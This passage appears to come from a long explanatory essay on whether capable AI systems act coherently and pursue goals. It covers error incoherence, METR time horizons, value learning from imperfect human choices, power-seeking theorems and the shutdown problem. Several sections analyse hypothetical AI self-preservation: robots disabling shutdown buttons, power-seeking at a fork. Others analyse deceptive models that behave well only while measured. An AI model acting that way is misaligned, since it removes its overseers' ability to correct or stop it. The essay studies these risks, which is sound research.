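The researchers also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser takes short steps downhill to the lowest point of a mathematical landscape that is much steeper in some directions than in others. Each network read its position as a string of digits and predicted the next step. The researchers then let it take steps on its own from 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, the networks finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much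 faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

However, the variance in this experiment must come from the different starting points. The networks always took their most probable step, so repeated walks from the same point would be identical. Suppose a network always stopped halfway to the bottom, and its starting points lay evenly around the bottom. Its end points would too, so it would have no bias and an error incoherence of 1, even though it failed in the same way every time.

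### What the critics dispute

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a stable wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accepts that the paper could have honestly reported a link between incoherence and task length, but rejects most of the conclusions it draws from its results. He points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence close to 1, which is no reason to think that it lacks goals or that its goals are compatible with people's interests. By the same measure, a model that gives the same answer to everything would count as highly coherent.

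He also thinks the paper gives too much weight to the cases where larger models did worse. Gemma 3's error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. He adds that the small networks in the optimiser experiment were biased because they lacked ability, which isn't the same as having the wrong aim.

A reader of his post also objected that the best strategy in some games is to act at random. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random and equally often can't be exploited, but a measure that treated variation as error would class her as incoherent. The objection doesn't undermine the results on multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer, but it limits what the measure could show about strategic behaviour.

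In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because it can also mean how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single run agree. Hägele and colleagues revised the paper to use "error-incoherence" instead. They also toned down their blog post, where they now describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

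Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper itself, saying that it found a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error incoherence in two of three settings and a mixed one in the third. But the two settings are his 2023 survey and the optimiser experiment, and the mixed result comes from the language models. His stronger argument is that developers work hard to reduce a model's total error but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. So we can't infer from models becoming more reliable whether their remaining errors will be mostly bias or mostly variance.

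David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's post, suggested why the division might matter. A highly capable system with the wrong goal should know which action serves that goal and take it nearly every time, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures would then be some evidence that the system doesn't have such a goal. RobertM replied that a deceptive model could behave well while researchers were measuring it. If it gave the correct answer, 10, in every test and 12 once deployed, the tests would show no error to divide. Sohl-Dickstein says this kind of deception maps cleanly onto bias, but that is true only once the model acts on its aim.

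The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues believe that nothing in their tasks rewarded the models for the wrong thing, so their experiments leave out the situation in which training is most likely to produce a consistent wrong goal. If developers do reward the wrong thing, a perfectly trained model will do it every time, and all its error will be bias. The researchers expect such errors to dominate as models improve, and they recommend more work on preventing them.

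### The growing length of tasks

If models were becoming less coherent in the ordinary sense as they grew more capable, they should struggle with long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR and elsewhere, introduced the 50% time horizon to track this. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

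Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the figures for several leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts the more recent rate at about tenfold a year. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!, May 2026) reported a horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

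The latest time-horizon estimates are rough. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few unsolved tasks to determine its upper limit. METR also cautions that measurements around 16 hours are noisy.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in those companies' real research. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

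### What long tasks require

Even on tidy tasks, a model needs more than knowledge to reach a longer horizon. If a task has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model must get each step right 99.93% of the time to finish half the time. A model that can notice and fix its mistakes can make more of them and still finish, but it has to keep track of its goal. The growth in horizons is therefore good evidence that models, with the programs around them, have become better at pursuing an assigned goal through a long series of actions.

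The network's share of that improvement is less certain. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. A program that runs the tests after every change and returns the errors to the network helps keep the work on course. That part of the improvement would disappear if the network ran in a simpler program.

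Time horizons also can't distinguish bias from variance. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may solve the same half every time, or it may solve each task on half its attempts. A horizon could therefore grow while error incoherence rose, fell or stayed the same, so METR's results don't contradict those of Hägele and colleagues.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. The lower figure suggests that the model often fails at some fairly short tasks and can complete some long ones, for reasons unrelated to length. Steady drift off task therefore can't fully explain the model's failures, though METR has few long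 tasks and both figures are uncertain.

Finishing a long task doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal of its own. It might spend twelve hours strengthening one company's defences against hackers, then another twelve breaking into a different company's systems in an authorised test, much like the robot that drives to whatever destination its operator types in. Success on both tasks wouldn't show what the model would do without instructions, even if one described its single goal as doing what it is told.

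### Which kinds of coherence rise

Researchers disagree about the trend partly because they disagree about what to measure. The table separates the kinds of coherence they have tested in AI models from one that they have not yet compared across model generations.

| Kind of coherence | Evidence | Trend as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Stated choices between very different outcomes fit a utility function | Mazeika and colleagues | Rises, in models up to 2024 |
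| Improving an option slightly never makes a model choose it less often | Ajayi and colleagues | No consistent trend with size |
| A model keeps to an assigned task for longer | METR | Rises, on well-defined software tasks |
| Answers to the same question vary less around their average | Hägele and colleagues | Generally rises |
| The errors that remain are the same from run to run | Hägele and colleagues | Rises on easy questions, level or falling on the hardest |
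| A goal that nobody assigned guides behaviour across many tasks | No comparison across generations | Unmeasured |

The growth in time horizons fits Arbital's account of where coherence comes from, since a model that loses track of its task doesn't get the reward. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The trouble current models have in keeping to an assigned goal is therefore a poor guide to how later systems will behave.

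Omohundro's prediction depends on the last row of the table, because his chess robot has the goal of winning whether or not anyone has asked it to play. Zhou and Ackerman's method could provide the missing measurement if researchers applied it to successive generations of models and to hours-long tasks. If the outcomes a model prefers began to affect how well or how long it worked, and the effect grew from one generation to the next, that would be evidence of a goal that persists across tasks. A longer time horizon or lower error incoherence would not be evidence of such a goal.

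## Learning values from people who are not utility maximisers

To act for people, an AI system needs some account of what they want, whether or not it has goals of its own. Few people could write such an account down, so value learning tries to infer it. Every value learning method needs a choice model, an assumption about how wants produce choices. When the stranded passenger takes the €400, the choice model determines how strongly this suggests that she dislikes risk rather than that she ticked the wrong box. A learner with the wrong choice model can misjudge what she wants no matter how many of her choices it observes.

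### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two uses for this. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver only needs a reward function that leads to good driving, but someone who wants to know what the driver cares about needs the driver's own.

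Most methods use one of three choice models:

- Optimality: the person always takes an action with the highest expected total reward.
- Boltzmann rationality: she is more likely to take better actions, but sometimes takes worse ones.
- Maximum causal entropy: she maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions random.

Boltzmann rationality is the usual way to model a noisily rational person. It makes the probability of choosing an option *c* proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

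$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, U(c)}$$

With two options, this is the logit formula, with *β* equal to 1/*s*. A learner can turn the formula round to get the utility gap between two options from how often she picks each:

$$u(A) - u(B) = s \ln \frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)}$$

If a person picks A over B 70% of the time, a Boltzmann learner infers a utility gap of 0.85 when the noise level *s* is set to 1, and 1.69 when it is set to 2. Her choices between A and B aren't enough to determine which noise level is right. If the same noise level applies to all her choices, a wrong value does little harm, because it scales every gap by the same factor. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong noise level still ranks all policies in the right order.

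A learner can misrank a person's preferences if the noise in their choices varies. Suppose a traveller picks a quiet hotel room over a noisy one 70% of the time, with a noise level of 2 because she books late at night. She picks a cheap room over an expensive one 80% of the time, with a noise level of 1. The true utility gaps are 1.69 for quiet and 1.39 for price. A learner that assumes a noise level of 1 throughout estimates the gaps as 0.85 and 1.39, so it wrongly concludes that price matters more to her than quiet.

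### The same assumption in training

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains that developers assume raters are noisily rational when they fit a reward model to human comparisons. If raters tend to pick the more confident answer when they can't check the facts, the fitted reward will favour confidence, because the formula treats mistakes as random rather than consistent.

Pooling many raters causes a further problem. Suppose 70% of the comparisons favour a blunt answer over a gentle one. At a noise level of 1, the inferred utility gap is 0.85. The gap is the same whether every rater slightly prefers bluntness but wavers, or 70% always choose the blunt answer and 30% never do. In the second case, no single utility function describes all the raters, but training would still make the model blunter with everyone.

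### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't work out the right choice model from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns her wants into behaviour, including all her skills and biases. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more data would not help.

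Consider a woman who eats lunch every day and looks both ways before she crosses the road.

| Planner | What she wants | Why she behaves as she does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | To be fed and safe | It serves her wants best |
| Anti-rational | To be hungry and run over | It serves her wants worst |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |

All three accounts predict her behaviour perfectly, but an AI system that accepted the anti-rational one would try to starve her. People would reject that account as absurd. A natural way to make a machine reject it too is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Their argument has five steps:

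1. Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because some planner turns the one into the other.
2. No planner and reward function can be much simpler than the behaviour they explain, since running the planner on the reward function reproduces that behaviour.
3. An indifferent planner is hardly more complex than the behaviour, because it consists of the behaviour plus an instruction to ignore the reward.
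4. A rational planner can be almost as simple if the reward function rewards whatever she does, like Shah's all-purpose utility function. Two minus signs turn this into an anti-rational account.
5. The same two minus signs work on any account, including the right one. A learner that had found her real wants and biases would have an almost equally simple account in which her wants were the exact opposite.

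So we can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't claim to prove, that the right account is more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason is that it would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change how much that person will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right account had the shortest program.

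This ambiguity matters because two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions about her but require an AI system to treat her in opposite ways. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where people can use either of two theories of gravity if both make the same predictions.

### How wrong the choice model can be

Since behaviour alone doesn't determine the choice model, researchers have to assume one, and it will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each standard model can tolerate. The optimality model tolerates none. With the Boltzmann model, the learner will still find the best policy if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally.

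Random slips satisfy this condition, but systematic errors may not. Suppose going for a run is best for Ainslie's early riser, but she goes back to bed most mornings. A Boltzmann learner would conclude that she prefers to stay in bed. To learn how she ranks all policies, not just which is best, the learner must have everything right except the noise level.

That analysis counts any difference, however small, between the inferred and true rewards as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between the two rewards, which is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate find that a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they consider very large.

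For example, suppose a woman values a reward tomorrow at 90% of the same reward today, but the learner assumes 95%. The learner could infer a reward function that gives her a bonus of 950 for entering a certain shop and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it the next day. At the assumed rate the two cancel, so they don't affect the learner's predictions of what she will do. At her real rate, the penalty counts for only 900 today, so visiting the shop is worth 50. If both numbers were a thousand times larger, the learner would predict her behaviour equally well, but an AI system that combined the inferred reward function with her real discount rate would sacrifice almost anything else to get her to the shop. A smaller error in the discount rate could do the same damage if the numbers were larger.

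A small error about what her actions lead to, or in recording her behaviour, can have a similar effect. If she picks A 50.5% of the time and the observer records 49.5%, the learner will infer the wrong preference. The measure can be harsh here, because it ignores how strong a preference is, and she barely cares which of the two she gets.

These are worst cases, so they rule out a general guarantee but do not show how large the errors usually are. A learner that considered only modest rewards would never infer that she gets huge bonuses for visiting a shop. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, as long as it doesn't exclude the true reward. They leave open whether a similar result holds for the hyperbolic discounting that Ainslie describes.

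### What the behaviour of a perfect maximiser reveals

Even a rational agent's behaviour in one setting may not reveal what it would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this for an AI system that maximises expected utility in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the observer can record how much utility each decision brings, and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed setting.

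In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients already had. Two models of the disease fit the original data exactly but make different predictions about the new patients.

| | Patients who do well on treatment 1 | Patients who do well on treatment 2 |
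|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the other | 80% | 40% |

An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose. Given the data, the AI must still believe that treatment 2's success rate among the new patients is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than treatment 1's. Without data, it could believe the difference was anything from −100 to 100 points.

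Sometimes behaviour is enough to rule out a choice. Suppose 90% of the original patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and that among them treatment 2 worked for 80% and treatment 1 for 20%. Even if treatment 2 always failed and treatment 1 always worked for the other 10% of patients, treatment 2 would be ahead by 44 percentage points (72 − 18 − 10), so the AI would certainly choose it. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

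An observer trying to learn a person's values is in a weaker position, because nobody can record a person's utility directly. Bellot and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the AI pursues something other than the utility that the observer records. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the AI's past behaviour doesn't rule out anything it might do in a new setting. The observer can rule some things out by assuming, for example, that at least 90% of the outcomes recorded as good are also good by the AI's own standard. The observer has to supply that assumption because it can't be inferred from the data, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that a learner studying people must also supply assumptions of its own.

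### Building human limits into the choice model

Researchers could improve the choice model by adding known biases, such as loss aversion or hyperbolic discounting, but the learner will still misread any bias they have missed. The learner could instead infer a person's biases and wants together, but it then needs some restriction on what the biases can be, or it again can't rule out the anti-rational account.

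*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that resource-rational analysis could be used to restrict the learner to planners that make sensible use of limited time and computing power. This would exclude the anti-rational planner, which puts effort into choosing actions that defeat its own goals. It would also let the learner infer goals from failed plans and give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer.

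The traveller looking for a hotel shows how this could work. Suppose she keeps looking after finding a room at €75 but books one at €68. If she searches sensibly, and prices range evenly from €50 to €150 as before, the time and effort of checking one more room must be worth between €1.62 and €3.13 to her. A learner that took this into account would not infer that she disliked an identical €52 room she never found. But it would need data on her search and would have to assume that she searched sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that researchers could explain people's biases in general as good uses of limited resources, and say it would be extremely difficult in practice.

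If people have no single utility function, this approach works only in part. Resource-rational models mostly keep a utility function and add a penalty for thinking, so they can explain why someone falls short of her goals but not why she has no ranking of her options. If the violinist takes the orchestra job on some days and the teaching job on others, such a model will treat the jobs as nearly tied and attribute the variation to noise or haste. A model with hyperbolic discounting could describe the early riser accurately, but it would not determine whether an assistant should follow the preference she had when she set the alarm or the one she had when she switched it off.

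### Normative assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann say that a learner needs normative assumptions to answer that question, such as which wants are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where she is going wrong.

Language models may have picked up some of these assumptions from human writing. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people interpret someone else's choices, using 47 decisions in which a person chose one group of sweets over others. Choosing sweet X over A and B together, for example, suggests a stronger liking for X than choosing it over A alone. GPT-4o and people ranked the decisions by how strongly they suggested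 a liking for X. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. With electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

A model can agree with people about what a choice means without understanding how people choose. Liu and colleagues also asked models to predict people's choices in the gambling problems from Peterson and colleagues. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected payoff, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. The predictions correlated with the actual choices at 0.61. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people had been.

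That test measures rationality by expected money rather than expected utility. Someone who consistently dislikes risk would look irrational by this measure, so the 0.48 overstates how far people are from having a utility function. The models also date from 2024. The mistake still matters for value learning, because a model that assumes people maximise expected money can explain the passenger's €400 only as an error or as a sign that she wants something other than money. People also overestimate how rational others are, so a human reviewer might not notice the mistake.

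Learners can also use other evidence, such as what people say they want or how they respond to corrections. Skalse and Abate recommend combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources, but each source needs its own choice model. If someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other, the two kinds of evidence conflict, and the learner needs a further assumption to decide which to trust.

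Normative assumptions can still work if people have no single utility function. A rule such as "follow what the person would want after careful thought" selects one set of preferences from several. But the more sets there are, the more the result depends on the rule rather than the person. Careful thought may also lead people to different conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais problem, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. An AI system that supplied the arguments would partly determine the preferences it then reported.

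### Changing the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong thing to align AI systems with. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or artistic merit, and a bare ranking leaves those out. Without the reasons, a learner has little basis for predicting what someone would endorse in a new situation. The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages:

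1. Evaluate: the person judges the options separately by each value that matters to her.
2. Commensurate: she weighs those values against one another as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked.
3. Decide: she acts on whatever ranking results.

For the violinist, this model would record that the orchestra is better for music, that teaching is better for money, and that she has no rate of exchange between the two. A learner could store a separate utility for each value, as in the table of her two subagents, and rank one job above another only if it is at least as good on both values and better on at least one. It would then rank the teaching job at €41,000 above the same job at €40,000, but would ask her about the choice between teaching and the orchestra instead of treating it as a tie that a small pay rise could break.

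This way of representing preferences doesn't need a single utility function, but it makes learning harder. The learner has to discover several sets of utilities and how the person weighs them, and many combinations fit the person's behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that language models could help by supplying an approximate understanding of concepts such as helpfulness within a more structured model of how people decide.

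The paper's more radical proposal is to align each AI system with norms that suit its role, negotiated by the people affected. A general-purpose assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, and a narrower system with criteria specific to its task. Reward learning would remain in use for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

The violinist's gap and the early riser's reversals are much less of a problem for this proposal. A norm that an assistant must ask before exceeding a budget works whether or not its user has a utility function. Under that norm, if the value an assistant placed on a hotel's club shifted, as Reusens and colleagues found with Gemini, the assistant would ask the user instead of making an expensive booking.

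A good assistant still has to work out what its user wants, so it needs a model of how people choose, though mistakes in that model would do less damage. Norms also need a source, and if people negotiate them, the outcome will depend on judgements that may be no more stable than preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order in which questions are asked can change how people assess their own values.

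## What agent foundations can assume about AI systems

Agent foundations often studies AI systems that nobody has built yet, so its researchers have more freedom in what they assume than value learning researchers, who have to deal with people as they are. The field's best-known results concern whether AI systems will seek power, whether a useful system can also let people switch it off, and how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Some of these results hold approximately for a system that only roughly fits a utility function, while others no longer apply if even one axiom fails.

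### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Omohundro argued informally that his chess robot would resist being unplugged. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a related result about most of the goals an agent could have. The agents in their proof act in an environment with finitely many states, always know which state they are in, and receive a reward in each. They also act optimally, meaning that no other policy would earn them more reward.

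The proof rests on a counting argument. Suppose a robot can either turn left and shut down for good, or turn right and spend the rest of its time at a harbour, a market or a library. If the utilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 are assigned to these four outcomes at random, shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible assignments. A robot that maximises utility therefore avoids shutdown in the other 18, or 75% of the time.

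The particular numbers don't matter as long as they differ. Whenever shutdown has the highest utility, swapping that utility with the harbour's, the market's or the library's produces a robot that turns right. So for every assignment of utilities that makes the robot shut down, there are three others that make it stay on.

Turner and colleagues connect this count to power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

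$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, and *V*\* is the highest total reward an agent could get from there. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a robot that has shut down has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, while a robot that can settle in either of two states has a power of 0.67, the average of the higher of two draws. In many environments, the actions that are optimal for most reward functions also lead to states with more power.

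The 75% figure depends on how far ahead the robot looks. If a stretch of road separates the fork from the three outcomes, a robot that cares only about the next state compares shutdown with the road, and turns right only half the time. Turner and colleagues' most widely applicable results are about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. They expect their main conclusions to generalise beyond optimal agents, but only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense.

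### What happens when the robot is not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They find the same tendency in Boltzmann choosers, in agents that accept any outcome above a threshold, and even in agents that minimise their utility. Swapping the utilities of outcomes can redirect all of these agents from one outcome to another. If *n* different swaps redirect an agent from shutdown to something else, then under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the possible utility assignments, the agent is at least as likely to stay on as to shut down. At the fork, *n* is 3, which gives 75% again.

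So a system doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser for the result to apply. How much its imperfections matter depends on what they are. Suppose the robot maximises utility in half of its choices and does something else in the other half. If it flips a coin between left and right, it avoids shutdown with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

| What the robot does in the other half of its choices | How often it avoids shutdown overall |
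|---|---|
| Maximises utility there too | 75% |
| Flips a coin between left and right | 62.5% |
| Picks one of the four outcomes at random | 75% |
| Turns left out of habit | 37.5% |

A chooser that picks among the outcomes at random still goes right 75% of the time, because three of the four lie to the right. For the same reason, a Boltzmann chooser averages 75% across the 24 assignments, however noisy it is. A consistent habit has a much larger effect than noise. Turner and Tadepalli mention a "stubborn" chooser that does the same thing whatever its utilities are, and their theorem does not cover it. A model that developers had successfully trained to accept shutdown during any task would be such a chooser, at least at this fork.

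The counting argument also depends on whether utilities are assigned to outcomes or to actions. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player can make five moves at the start. Suppose that only climbing down a ladder keeps the player alive. If utilities are assigned to where the player ends up, the ladder is the best move under most assignments, because a living player can reach many more places. If they are assigned to the moves themselves, the ladder is best under only one assignment in five, so the player usually dies and the same argument predicts the opposite of self-preservation. A system whose utilities depend partly on how it acts, like the delivery robot that refuses to cross a private garden, falls between these two cases.

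Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be easier to redirect, and so will show a stronger tendency to seek power. An early game-playing algorithm called DQN could not learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward could not send it to other rooms. A sentence of instructions is enough to redirect a language model. But their theorem counts every possible goal equally, and users and developers don't pick goals at random.

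### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that are consistent with an agent's training. Their example is an agent that learned to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fitted its training perfectly. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

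If the robot never came near the fork in training, we can't tell from its behaviour in training how it ranks shutdown against the market. Swapping the utilities of those two outcomes gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the learned goal is a random pick from all the goals that fit, so the counting argument applies again.

They also let the robot collect the reward for shutdown only once, while it can collect the harbour's reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward at every step is worth ten times a single one. If the four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is then the best option in only one case in 4,000. Turner and colleagues let a shut-down agent keep collecting its reward, which makes shutdown the best option in one case in four. The share of cases in which the robot avoids shutdown therefore changes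 from 75% to almost 100% because of a modelling choice that has nothing to do with the robot's psychology, so neither figure is a forecast.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for research into how likely they are to hold. Two of them fit current language models poorly:

- **Training gives the agent a goal.** Zhou and Ackerman detected no improvement in models' work when it would bring about an outcome the models preferred, so there is little evidence that current models pursue goals across tasks without instructions.
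- **The new situation has nothing in common with training.** Developers can include shutdown in training, and the text that models learn from is full of machines that someone switches off.

The assumption that training picks a goal at random is also doubtful. If later training mostly selects a familiar character, as the persona selection model proposes, some goals that fit the training are far more likely than others. For example, if 80% of trained robots accept shutdown at the fork and the rest have random utilities, only 15% of all the robots avoid shutdown. The 15% depends almost entirely on the 80%, which would have to be measured in experiments.

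### From staying on to taking control

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that these theorems support fears of an AI takeover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

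Thorstad's most original objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of many connected states in which an agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If the left turn leads to nine such states and the right turn still leads to three outcomes, a robot with random utilities now turns left 75% of the time. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. But a sensible robot might see little difference between counting sheep and being switched off. If so, the prediction is wrong, counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, and the original argument loses its support too.

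The objection is strong against using the counts as probabilities, but weaker against Omohundro's argument, which involves no counting. A robot that wants to win chess games can't win any in Dreamland, however many rooms there are. Whether a robot stays out of Dreamland depends on whether it cares about something outside. The theorems assume an answer by giving every state its own independent utility.

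Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises its own utilities, not some rearrangement of them. A robot that ranks shutdown first will shut down, even if it would avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of its utilities. The rearrangements matter only if slightly different training could easily have produced them. Krakovna and Kramar assume something like this, but they do not derive it from how networks learn.

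Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a more favourable view. He concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that it may not predict much, because one can't always tell which option offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If so, the theorems may matter more for very capable systems than for today's, though we still can't infer from them which goals those systems will have.

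### The shutdown problem

The power-seeking theorems concern goals that nobody chose with shutdown in mind. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make a system shut down when someone presses a button, give it no reason to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise let it do its job. None of the proposals they examined met all of these requirements.

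To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a warehouse robot gets a utility of 10 from finishing its work, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press its shutdown button before it finishes. The robot can disable the button, which lowers its utility by 1, or press the button itself. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

| Utility of being shut down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Press the button |
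|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | **9** | 0 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | **10** |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | **20** |

The robot disables the button if shutdown is worth too little and presses it if shutdown is worth too much. It has no reason to interfere when shutdown is worth exactly 10, but if a large order raises the value of finishing to 20, disabling the button is worth 19 and leaving it alone only 18. Designers could make the utility of shutdown adjust automatically to match the value of carrying on, but Soares and colleagues found that such a system would still have no reason to keep its button working or to put one in any other machine it built.

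Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) made the difficulty more precise by proving that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when doing so sets back their other goals. One key condition is completeness, and his earlier essay on coherence theorems had argued that a capable agent need not satisfy this axiom. He therefore proposes building agents with incomplete preferences.

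Thornley's agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. The warehouse robot would rather pack five boxes by noon than four, but it has no preference between shutting down at ten and working until noon. This is a gap, like the violinist's, rather than a tie, so packing one more box by noon would not create a preference. Disabling the button takes time, so the robot would pack fewer boxes whether it stopped at ten or at noon. In return it would gain only a longer run, which it doesn't prefer.

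An agent that lacks a preference between run lengths can normally choose either, so Thornley adds a principle for uncertain situations, under which the agent won't give up anything to change how long it is likely to run. He and several colleagues tested a way of training such agents in small grid worlds. They reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length, and the agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins efficiently within each run.

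### Gradual and sudden failures

As a maximiser makes more of its choices by flipping a coin at the fork, the rate at which it avoids shutdown falls gradually from 75% to 50%. Thornley's theorem, by contrast, implies nothing about what an agent will do with the button if the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, because one of the theorem's conditions is then false.

Agents with incomplete preferences can still be unsafe. A robot might be unable to rank the harbour against the library and still prefer both to shutting down. Safety depends on which options the agent cannot rank, and training could get this slightly wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot ends up with a small preference for the longer run, worth 0.5 on the scale in the table. If there is a 20% chance that the button will be pressed, disabling it gains the robot 0.1. The robot would not give up 1 to disable the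 button, but it would give up 0.05. An imperfect version of Thornley's proposal therefore protects only against forms of resistance that require a large sacrifice, and a more capable system is likely to find forms that require less.

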